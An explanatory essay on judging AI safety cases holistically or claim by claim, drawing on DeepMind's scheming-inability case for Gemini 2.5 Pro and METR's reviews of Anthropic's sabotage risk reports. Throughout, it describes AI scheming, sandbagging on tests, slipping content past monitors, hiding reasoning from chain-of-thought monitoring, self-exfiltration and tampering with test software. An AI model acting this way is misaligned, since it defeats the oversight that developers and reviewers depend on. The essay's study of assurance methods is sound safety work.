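# Holistic versus decomposed judgement of AI safety cases

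## What is a safety case, and what are the two ways of judging one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use in a specified setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and weapons, and since 2024 researchers and developers have also written them for advanced AI models. The developer usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a product. A reviewer inside or outside the company then examines it, and a board or regulator decides. The reviewer can judge the argument claim by claim and combine the results, or judge it as a whole. The choice of method matters most when the reviewer cannot check some claims at all.

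The definition comes, with small changes of wording, from a British military standard, Defence Standard 00-56. Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, divide it into four components in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). The objectives state what "safe enough" means, for example a chance of less than one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills a thousand or more people. The arguments give reasons for thinking that the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope specifies the version of the system, the users and the safeguards for which all of this holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, since everyone is to assume that the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Test results or a list of good practices that the developer followed are therefore not enough without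 an argument from them to the conclusion that the system meets the objectives.

### From nuclear plants to AI models

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*). Traditionally, operators had shown that a plant was safe by following specific design rules. Under the newer approach, the regulator set goals and left operators to show how they met them. The reasoning was that the people who build and run a plant know best how to make it safe, and that written rules lag behind in industries that change fast. Other British industries followed, generally after a disaster. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988. Aviation and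 defence also adopted safety cases. The most recent industry to do so is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

There is little robust evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopted them on face validity. The main evidence Buhl and colleagues report is that practitioners mostly think safety cases work.

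Two 2024 papers brought safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In March, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy despite having the ability, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. In October, Buhl and colleagues described how companies and regulators could use safety cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began work on outline cases with two frontier developers, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote safety cases into their safety policies. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace this history in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* and think that AI researchers adopted the name but too little of the practice. Safety engineers build the case from the first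 design decisions through to decommissioning, while the AI literature mostly treats it as a justification that the developer assembles at deployment.

### DeepMind's argument about scheming

One published case serves as an example throughout. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals at odds with its developer's intentions. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed it from outside the company in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found the case unusually explicit about its own structure, which makes it useful here.

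The top-level claim, the conclusion of the case, is that the model in its deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Two component claims, each with claims of its own below it, carry the conclusion:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness. Stealth here means the ability to act without being caught by oversight. Situational awareness means knowing facts about itself and its deployment, using them to get things done, and seeking out more of them.
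- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top-human stealth or lacks sufficient situational awareness.

The argument is logically valid. Severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, and the model lacks at least one of them, so severe harm does not happen. Lacking either one is enough, whatever is true of the other. Whether the argument succeeds then depends on whether its claims are true.

The evidence for the second branch comes from five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth task, the model has to spot an opportunity for subversion, take it, and remove the traces. In most of the awareness tasks, it has to notice that it cannot finish a job unless it changes a configuration file. DeepMind claims that the model did worse than people on the stealth tasks and failed the awareness tasks.

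Those results support the conclusion only through a warrant, which is the reason why a set of lower claims or evidence supports the claim above it. A model's failure at a staged cover-up is evidence against its real-world stealth if the staged task requires the same ability as real scheming. DeepMind includes this warrant in its diagram as a separate claim, so a reader can dispute it. At other steps, DeepMind places the evidence directly under a claim, and the reader has to work out why the evidence supports it.

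A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or a step between them. DeepMind listed several against its own argument. For example, a model might act so fast that it escapes oversight without stealth, or it might be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Sandbagging is more damaging to the argument's structure because it would undermine both the stealth and the awareness results, so neither could serve as a backup for the other.

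### Two kinds of verdict

Suppose a safety case has a top-level claim C and component claims c₁ to cₙ. In a decomposed judgement, the reviewer reaches a separate verdict on each component claim and combines these by a stated rule to get the verdict on C. A strict rule accepts C only if every claim that C depends on passes. The rule can also be numerical. Clymer and colleagues allow for a version in which evaluators assign a probability to each node of the argument diagram and aggregate the probabilities into an overall estimate of risk. The logic of DeepMind's argument suggests accepting the conclusion if both stealth claims pass (that harm requires stealth and that the model lacks it) or if both awareness claims pass.

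A holistic judgement is a single verdict on the whole argument that the reviewer does not compute from separate verdicts on its claims. A judgement is decomposed if a second person, given only the verdicts on the component claims and any rule for combining them, could work out the verdict on the whole, and holistic if she would have to read the case herself.

Holistic judgement can still be careful. A reviewer may examine every claim, take notes on each, and then decide by asking whether the argument as a whole convinces him. A reviewer who fills in the probabilities, dislikes the total and overrules it has also made a holistic judgement.

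Established regulators seem to use a mixture of the two. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a document setting out what its inspectors should expect of claims, arguments and evidence, but describes it as broad guidance to support "their regulatory judgement". Clymer and colleagues worry that guidelines for assessing safety cases holistically "may lack objectivity", and they would turn as many of them as possible into hard standards. Their model is an aviation rule that requires a navigation system to place the aircraft within a circle of ten nautical miles' radius at a specified reliability. Feakins and colleagues object that rigid standards defeat the purpose of a safety case, which regulators introduced so that developers could argue from the circumstances of their own system. Both points have merit, because a fixed rule gives different reviewers the same answer from the same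 verdicts but doesn't account for anything its writer did not foresee.

This literature also uses "holistic" to describe how much a safety case covers. Habli and his colleagues at the University of York call for a safety case that covers the whole system: the model, the software and people around it, the social setting, and the ethical trade-offs. When Feakins and colleagues ask for a "holistic evaluation", they mean this breadth together with the full life cycle, and they criticise proposals for a separate "pretraining safety case", arguing that it would separate connected stages of development. This breadth doesn't determine how a reviewer judges the case. The York researchers draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that breaks a top-level goal into sub-goals supported by evidence, and a reviewer could easily judge such a diagram box by box. From here on, "holistic"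 refers only to the manner of judging.

### Why a reviewer may be unable to check a claim

A claim is uncheckable for a reviewer who cannot reach a well-founded verdict on it with the means they have. This can happen in at least four ways, and DeepMind's case has traces of them all.

Sometimes the developer has not supplied the evidence. DeepMind claims that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" in support. Barrett and colleagues looked for these in the paper and found a short analogy with the oversight of employees. They also had no access to the hazard analyses and risk targets that accompany a safety case in other industries, and could not tell which teams at Google would use the model or who would oversee it. An outsider cannot distinguish evidence that a developer withholds from evidence that never existed, so the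 reviewers added the qualifier "if the associated artifacts exist". Security and trade secrets can be reasonable grounds for withholding evidence. In such cases, the reviewers want the developer to state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and where possible show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access. AISI similarly wants parties with different kinds of expertise to inspect its more sensitive collaborations.

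A reviewer needs expertise to assess the evidence in a safety case, even when all of it is in plain view. The six members of Barrett's team each read the case alone and wrote down their doubts before their structured work began. The number of problems they spotted immediately clearly depended on their experience with AI, evaluations and safety assurance. Judging the claims requires all three. Someone who has built evaluations is needed to say whether a failed cover-up task means much, and someone who has studied accidents is needed to say whether default oversight would hold. Haddon-Cave (2017), the British judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, makes a related point in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He passes on a warning from the safety engineer Tim Kelly that a safety case needs people who can challenge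 it as well as people who can write it, and that the challengers are too often missing. With AI, there could eventually be no qualified challengers at all. DeepMind's list of defeaters includes a model whose coding or hacking skill exceeds human comprehension, in which case no employee could vouch for its work by reading it.

A safety case may also contain too much material to review. Haddon-Cave describes military safety cases full of "impenetrable detail", which gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and argument diagrams that were yards long. A reviewer may be able to check each claim in such a document and still never finish. DeepMind's case is much shorter, a single research paper, yet one round of review took about four person-months. The argument itself has a similar problem, because its claim about oversight assumes that people can review what the model produces.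 Barrett and colleagues point out that there may be more output than people can realistically read.

More access, training and time would in principle solve these problems, but they would not help with a claim that no adequate test can settle, and DeepMind's central claims appear to be of this kind. The evaluations record how a model behaves in particular tasks, while the safety claim is that the model lacks an ability throughout the deployment. A model that fails an awareness task may lack awareness, but it may instead lack persistence or skill with tools, or it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Barrett and colleagues argue that this last possibility risks making the reasoning circular. A model with some awareness could recognise the test and would have a reason to fail it, so anyone who trusts the result has already assumed part of what it is meant to establish.

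Better testing can narrow the gap. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers use human demonstrations to fine-tune the model on the tasks it is supposed to fail, since failure after that is much stronger evidence of inability. But they admit that testers are unlikely to think of every strategy a model or user might try. Barrett and colleagues go further, arguing from experience in other safety-critical industries that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot on their own give the assurance a high-stakes deployment requires. They also list the words "even if misaligned" in the top-level claim as untestable, presumably because DeepMind could test only the model as it was and had no copy known to be misaligned.

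An unchecked claim causes trouble for both kinds of judgement. A rule needs an input for every claim, so a reviewer who relies on one must reject the case, enter a guess, or leave the unchecked claim out of the calculation. A reviewer who judges the case as a whole can reach a verdict without checking the claim, but readers of the verdict can't tell whether the reviewer weighed that omission or overlooked it. Either way, a reviewer who accepts the case accepts a conclusion that may depend on something nobody has verified. What could justify accepting a case that contains unchecked claims?

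## How does a reviewer check a safety case claim by claim?

Before checking a safety case claim by claim, a reviewer has to know what the claims are and which evidence supports each one. Prose often leaves this unclear, so safety engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed strict rules for going through such a diagram step by step. Barrett and colleagues followed these rules when they reviewed DeepMind's argument about scheming. The rules determine part of the verdict, and the reviewer judges the rest.

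### The two notations

Since the 1970s, safety engineers have wanted a safety case to contain an argument that explains how the design and the tests together make the system safe. In the 1990s they began to organise this argument as a tree, with the conclusion at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two main notations for these trees date from that time and, for a reviewer, differ mostly in vocabulary. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the York researchers' format, a box called a strategy explains how the sub-goals establish the goal above them. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) calls the goals claims and the connecting box an argument.

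In the connecting box, the developer states the warrant, which is the reason the evidence supports the claim. This matters because accurate evidence may have no bearing on the claim above it. Feakins and colleagues object to a published CAE diagram that omits the box and places evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. DeepMind's diagram also omits the box at some steps.

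Neither notation specifies how strong a step has to be. In practice, many steps are inductive, meaning the lower claims make the upper claim more likely but don't guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby think inductive steps leave too many places where doubts can go unnoticed.

### What makes a step acceptable

Robin Bloomfield works at the safety consultancy Adelard and at City University in London, and John Rushby at SRI International, a research institute in California. They use CAE, but permit only five kinds of step:

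- A concretion step replaces a general claim with a more precise one. "The model cannot cause severe harm" might become "the model cannot cause an incident that kills more than 100 people".
- A decomposition step divides a claim over a list, such as the parts of a system or the hazards it faces, and makes a separate claim about each item.
- A substitution step argues from one property or description of the system to another, for example from a model's failure on test tasks to its lack of an ability in deployment.
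- A calculation step works out one quantity from others, such as the failure rate of a system from the failure rates of its parts.
- An evidence incorporation step connects an observation to a claim that reports it.

Each kind of step tends to fail in its own way. A decomposition fails if the list is incomplete, and a substitution fails if the first property does not imply the second. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) therefore suggests that reviewers could draw up the likely defeaters for each kind of step in advance and systematically check each step against them.

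All steps between claims should be deductive, so that the upper claim has to be true if the lower ones are. Suppose that a developer lists ten hazards and shows that the system controls each one. It does not follow that the system is safe, because there may be an eleventh hazard, or two of the ten may occur together. Bloomfield and Rushby close the gap with a side-claim, an extra claim whose job is to make the step valid. Here it would state that the list is complete and that the case covers the hazards both singly and in combination. The step then has the form

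(side-claim ∧ c₁ ∧ … ∧ cₙ) ⊃ parent claim

where ∧ means "and" and ⊃ means "implies".

This doesn't make the conclusion certain, since the claims on the left are only plausible. A developer can make any leap deductive by adding a side-claim that nothing is missing, and Bloomfield and Rushby even recommend such a placeholder while a case is under construction. The placeholder is useful because it states the doubt as a separate claim, which someone then has to support with evidence and a reviewer can reject if the support is too thin. Where no deductive step is credible, Bloomfield and Rushby accept an inductive one, provided that the developer acknowledges the gap and deals with it explicitly.

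Warrants often rest on specialist knowledge that would overcrowd the diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby borrow the example of a father who wants to know whether his son's teenage friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument for Tim is that he meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a good reputation, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. Bloomfield and Rushby would leave it to a separate "theory" to explain why these four points matter and whether they are enough. Specialists would write and review this theory, which here is an account of what makes young men safe drivers. The safety case then has to show only that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim. In aviation, a reviewer can rely on established theories of software testing. DeepMind cited no such theory for scheming, so its reviewers had to examine the reasoning from scratch.

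Machine learning makes this even harder. When a developer writes the safety case after building the system, someone has to discover why the system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this may be infeasible for AI systems, because these systems lack the kind of design that would show an engineer why they are safe.

### Weighing the evidence

The steps at the bottom of the tree need a different treatment because no rule of logic leads from a test log to a claim about the world. Bloomfield and Rushby first separate a claim about what someone measured from a claim about what the measurement means. Their example is from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. Because the count covered only planes that had survived, it showed where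 a plane could take hits and still come home. Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour for the areas with fewer holes, such as the engines, although the count had seemed to favour the fuselage.

The reviewer then asks whether the evidence would be likelier if the claim were true than if it were false. It isn't enough that the claim seems probable once the evidence is in, because the reviewer may have believed it all along. One measure, which the codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during the same war, is

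weight of evidence = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

where P(E | C) is the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true, and P(E | ¬C) is its probability if C is false. The weight is zero when the two are equal, and negative when the evidence counts against the claim.

Suppose a tool decides whether software has passed its tests, and the developer offers as evidence that the tool worked well on the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed since then, this evidence has no weight for the new requirements, because a tool that misjudges them could have done just as well on the old version.

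To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model without situational awareness would fail a test for it 95% of the time, and a model with situational awareness would fail 80% of the time because it gives up early or is sandbagging. A failure is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the model lacks awareness as if it has it, so a reviewer who started at even odds should become about 54% confident in the claim that the model lacks awareness. If the testers could get an aware model to fail only 10% of the time, for instance by training it on the task first, the ratio would be 9.5 and the reviewer's confidence should rise to about 90%. The result depends mostly on how often an aware model would fail, and nobody has a good way to measure that for a model that may be sandbagging.

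Bloomfield and Rushby mostly want reviewers to apply these ideas informally, with ratings such as low, medium and high. They treat numbers as an aid to thought, although *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a method for calculating numerical confidence in an argument.

### Defeaters and residual doubts

A reviewer who suspects something is wrong has a doubt, which further investigation should turn into a specific defeater at a particular place in the diagram. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish rebutting defeaters, where there is evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, where the support for a claim is inadequate, whether or not the claim is true. For example, the claim that an aircraft cannot crash is rebutted if it crashes, and undercut if the tests supporting the claim were run on the wrong version of its software.

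Developers should search for defeaters themselves, partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as favouring what one already believes. If an investigation shows that a worry was mistaken, the developer records why, so that the next reader with the same worry finds an answer. If the worry was right, the developer has to change the argument or the system. A developer can pad a list of resolved defeaters with trivial variations, so a long list is not in itself a good sign. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather judge how diligently people searched for defeaters, as safety engineers do with searches for hazards.

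Reviewers can also search for problems by building a counter-case. In the original proposal, this is a full safety case for the negation of the top-level claim, so for DeepMind's model, reviewers would argue that the model could cause severe harm. They can also build a weaker, more practical counter-case, arguing only that the developer has not adequately shown the system to be safe.

Some doubts remain after all this. Engineers may design a spacecraft to tolerate two faults, with good reason to expect no more than two, but a third is still possible. Bloomfield and Rushby say the developer should estimate the likelihood and the consequences, multiply them to get the risk, and decide openly whether to accept it. A doubt accepted in this way is called a residual doubt. The case is finished when it is "indefeasible", meaning that people have dealt with every doubt they know of and are confident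 that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision.

### How the method worked on DeepMind's case

Assurance 2.0 is not yet a common way of assessing confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an earlier attempt to apply it to an AI safety case (on cyber misuse), mentions a study of 19 practitioners. At most two of them named Assurance 2.0 as a method for gaining confidence.

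Each member of Barrett and colleagues' review team worked about one day a week for three months. The team worked from published documents, except that DeepMind clarified the intent of its top-level claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Bloomfield co-authored the review and helped to design its procedure, so the review's favourable assessment of Assurance 2.0 is not independent.

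The reviewers first had to establish what the case covered, and they filled in much of this themselves. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. The top-level claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but DeepMind argues only about harm through scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set the threshold at a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. "Internal deployment" could have meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also modelled the deployed system as eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's evaluations mainly tested one of these components, the language model.

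Two members then went through the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. They listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already noted. Some of the new ones concern DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. A model with stealth but no awareness might find the facts it needs in its instructions, and one with awareness but little stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. If either is possible, showing that the model lacks one of the two abilities is not enough, so the reviewers recommend that DeepMind argue that it lacks both.

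They also looked for historical evidence against the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, which DeepMind uses to argue that a model would need the stealth of a top human. They found two main counterexamples:

- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cite an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.
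- In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Nobody needed to hide anything in either case. An employee with access to an important system made a change, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was well below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its claim about oversight was meant to cover only deliberate sabotage. But DeepMind would then have to narrow its top-level claim, because a misaligned model might also cause harm without scheming. And if a careless change can get past the controls, a deliberate one that looks careless might too, without requiring the skill of a top human.

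Next the team weighed the evaluation results. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They considered whether the tasks measure the right ability, how clearly the model failed them, and whether the failure carries over to deployment. Their verdicts on the claims in the evaluation branch were as follows.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
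|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the ability that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top-human stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tasks | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

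The evidence moderately supports narrow claims about how the model performs on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supports the claims about deployment on which the conclusion depends. Barrett and colleagues found two of the five stealth evaluations really informative, one in which the model has to cover its tracks and one in which it has to get forbidden content past a monitor. A model could fail a third, on long-term strategy, merely because it plans badly. Nine of the eleven awareness tasks are configuration-file tasks, and the reviewers count only about three distinct tests among the eleven. After a model fails the first few configuration-file tasks, another failure is expected and adds little evidence.

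The reviewers gave no numbers because they found the probabilities too subjective and the pieces of evidence too entangled. The main disagreement was about whether the tasks measure the right thing. The two members who did the weighing, the most mathematical part of the method, valued it because it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but they said that the outputs "were not directly useful".

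The reviewers had almost nothing to assess for residual doubts. DeepMind had listed defeaters and said that its case should still hold in the near future, but it had not estimated the risks or explained why they were acceptable. The reviewers concluded that nobody could accept the remaining risk on that basis. They also did not assess overall confidence, because they considered this most useful after a case has passed the checks on its logic and its defeaters.

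### The three counter-cases

After going through the parts, the team built three counter-cases of the weaker kind, which do not try to show that severe harm will occur.

The first is an objection to the use of evaluations. It combines six arguments, including sandbagging and the narrowness of the tests, and any one of them would be enough if it were strong enough. The most general is that engineers typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm, and Barrett and colleagues know of no way to do that by testing a system from the outside. They add that evaluations of stealth will stop working once a model is stealthy enough to beat them, and DeepMind gives no way of knowing when that has happened.

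The second objection concerns the reliance on human oversight. DeepMind assumes that its staff will watch a model at least as well as managers watch employees, but does not specify who may stop the model, or how quickly. The reviewers challenge this reliance with one of DeepMind's own results, from an evaluation of decision sabotage in which models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. A misaligned model could also weaken oversight if AI systems help to write the monitors and tests that later oversee AI.

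In the third counter-case, the team argues that tests of a product are never enough, and asks about the organisation behind it. An evaluation of one version is weak evidence about the next unless someone controls the changes. The testing software might be faulty, or a model with access to it might have tampered with it. Commercial pressure might lead managers to relax oversight, and the staff who set the thresholds might lack the necessary competence. These are standard concerns in aviation and nuclear power. But they would defeat any AI safety case that relies on evaluations alone, however good the evaluations are, and Barrett and colleagues themselves say that the shortcomings they found reflect the state of the field. DeepMind can learn more about the flaws in this particular argument from the other two counter-cases.

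### What the team saw before the structured work

Before applying the method, the six members read the case and listed their doubts, which allows a rough comparison between a plain reading and the method. Barrett and colleagues report that the pooled lists already included many of the problems they later documented. The readers could also already see that the case was incomplete. With closer contact with DeepMind, the team might have quickly rejected the case on grounds found very early, and asked for the missing analyses before spending more time on it.

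At the end of the project, the reviewers went back to the lists and found several significant points that six weeks of structured review had not developed. First, DeepMind argues about whether the model can scheme and leaves aside how inclined it is to. Second, it treats the ability as all or nothing, though a model might have it in part. Third, a model doesn't need stealth where monitoring is ineffective. Fourth, DeepMind's argument from inability relies on human oversight, so it looks partly like an argument from control. At least three of these four points are about the framing of the whole argument, which a reviewer who goes from box to box can easily miss.

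The contribution of the structured steps is harder to judge because the published account summarises the early doubts without listing them all. Some findings plainly took more work than a first reading. Someone had to compare the eleven awareness tasks to learn that nine were variations on one idea. Someone also had to read DeepMind's sources to find that a paper by Ngo and colleagues, which DeepMind cites for the need for situational awareness, also describes alignment failures that don't require it. The steps seem to have turned general suspicions into specific objections that DeepMind could answer. That matters a good deal in a dispute between a developer and a regulator, even if the overall verdict stays the same.

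These results don't come from a controlled comparison. The same people did the unstructured reading first and the structured review second, and they spent far longer on the review. They had also studied CAE and Assurance 2.0 the week before, so they had just learned what to look for when they did the "unstructured" reading. Their early doubts look impressive partly because six people pooled them, and a single reader might have caught much less. There is also no independent list of the case's real flaws against which to score either approach. A fair test would plant some known errors in a case and give it to different reviewers, some with the method and some without, for the same amount of time.

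### Where the reviewer still has to judge the whole

Even a reviewer who follows every rule has to judge more than the individual claims, most clearly when checking whether the list of hazards is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby make completeness a side-claim, and suggest as evidence that competent people diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis. Those people could still have missed hazards. Barrett and colleagues modelled the deployed system, brainstormed about it, and found dangers that DeepMind's argument does not address. In one of their scenarios, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access, a colleague approves its plausible change, and much of Google Cloud goes down. The assistant needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to cause this. DeepMind's diagram starts from the premise that harm requires both, so a reviewer would not have found this scenario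 by checking the diagram's claims. Completeness is formally one component claim, but to judge it the reviewer has to think about the whole system and what the developer left out.

Residual doubts raise a similar difficulty. A reviewer can estimate the risk from each doubt separately and find each one small, but whether the risks are tolerable together depends on how many there are, whether they share a cause, and how valuable the deployment is. Bloomfield and Rushby ask human evaluators to attest that the residual doubts are negligible, and give no formula to replace their judgement. For a model like Gemini 2.5 Pro, the evaluators usually wouldn't have even the separate estimates.

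The review's table of verdicts contains another, smaller example. The reviewers found moderate support for the two lower claims about stealth but weak support for the claim above them. That may well be right, since a chain of two moderately supported claims can be weak, but they state no rule for combining two moderate verdicts into a weak one. They reached the upper verdict by reconsidering what the tests could show, including about a deployed system with tools and monitors around it, so in that respect their judgement was holistic even though they had filled in every row.

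The reviewer's final task is to make the decision. In Assurance 2.0, an argument is "sound" only if every step passes and evaluators find the residual doubts negligible. Bloomfield and Rushby do not let this rule settle the decision, because they hold that confidence in a case is a human judgement that no single measure can replace. They expect evaluators to understand why the system is safe, follow the argument as a whole, and probe some parts in depth, but not to examine every detail. There is no agreed way to tell whether an evaluator has this understanding. *Understanding* (2026), which maps the philosopher Catherine Elgin's theory of knowledge onto Assurance 2.0, lists ways of demonstrating "grasp" among the topics that still need work.

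Bloomfield and Rushby instead ask for a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluators write down how they understand the system and its issues, what they think of the case, and what they have decided about deployment. A second reader could see which doubts the evaluators had considered and which they had chosen to accept, and could argue with those choices, though she could not calculate the decision from the statement.

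## How do reviewers of frontier AI models handle claims they cannot check?

The team that reviewed DeepMind's argument worked almost entirely from published documents. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had much better access to Anthropic, Claude's developer. Between October 2025 and May 2026, METR published three reviews of Anthropic's arguments that the Claude models posed little risk. It agreed with the main conclusion each time, although it could not check some of the claims behind it and thought others poorly supported.

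Anthropic makes these arguments in risk reports, which are a developer's published assessments of the risk from its models and are often more loosely structured than safety cases. The first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It listed nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors or copying itself out of the company's control. It also made three general claims about Opus 4: that it is unreliable at long and complex tasks, that it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on such tasks, and that it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

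This argument is decomposed in outline, because Anthropic infers that the total risk is low from the small contribution of each of nine pathways. But Anthropic says only that each pathway contributes "little" risk and gives no figures to add up, so someone has to judge whether the combined risk is still low.

### What METR saw and what it took on trust

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment assessments, and the internal evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. The public version leaves out some details of how Anthropic filters data, trains models and changes them between generations. METR thought these redactions were justified because the details would help competitors and add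 little to public understanding.

Only a few of the redactions mattered to METR's verdict. They concerned the differences between Opus 4 and the models before and after it, including an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in algorithms. Anthropic used the estimate to argue that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than its predecessor. METR saw the estimate, which is redacted from the public report, and some of the method behind it, but could not verify the estimate and had to trust it.

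METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of ten assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability, that nobody had seen it deliberately underperform on tests, and that it had no surprising features METR didn't know about. Only the developer can confirm most of these. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. To check the answers, METR got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time of publication, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This was a very light check, because one employee is unlikely to know about all ten subjects.

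Another of METR's follow-up questions was much more productive. Claude models reason through a problem in writing before they answer, and Anthropic monitors this chain of thought for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave the bad intentions out. Anthropic first told METR that it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The original claim was apparently an honest mistake. METR asked for further detail in only five areas, so similar mistakes could remain in others.

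For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again shared the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought that the five redacted passages did not have a large influence on its conclusions. Some of Anthropic's private answers, which the public knows only through METR's review, led METR to drop or downgrade objections. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of these by hand. METR then reduced a significant objection to a minor one.

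Another private answer changed two of METR's judgements. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. It later told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A reviewer who applied each piece of evidence only to the claim it directly concerned would have missed the second effect.

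METR and Anthropic had a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic reviewed each text before publication. For the 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication, a power METR wants removed from future reviews. METR reports only one change, which was to reword a minor point about Opus 4.6 to reveal less about the model's training. METR publishes both its review of the original report and an updated review that accounts for Anthropic's corrections, and it recommends reading the first. This is useful because readers can see which weaknesses existed before the reviewer pointed them out. But the arrangement assumes that the developer answers in good faith, and it would probably not stop a developer that set out to mislead the reviewers.

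### Verdicts on the parts and on the whole

METR gives each major claim in a report separate ratings for the reasoning, for whether the developer has explained the evidence clearly and supplied what it easily could, and for whether METR agrees with the claim. A clear account of weak evidence can count as "sufficient" information. The table shows how much METR agreed with the claims in its first two reviews.

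| Claims | Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Each pathway contributes little risk | Agree on all nine | Agree on five, mostly agree on three |
| General claims about the model | Agree on one, mostly agree on two | Agree on two, mostly agree on one, uncertain on one |
| Catastrophic sabotage risk is very low | Agree | Agree |

METR agreed less strongly with the parts in the second review than in the first, but its overall answer stayed the same. METR states no rule for combining the separate ratings into the overall one, so the overall verdict is holistic by the definitions used here.

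The overall verdict also affects how METR rates individual issues. METR calls an issue "significant" if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but does not affect the report's key conclusion, and "critical" if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. A reviewer therefore needs a view on the key conclusion before grading any serious issue. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reviews, but this does not independently support its agreement with Anthropic, because a critical issue would by definition have made METR significantly disagree.

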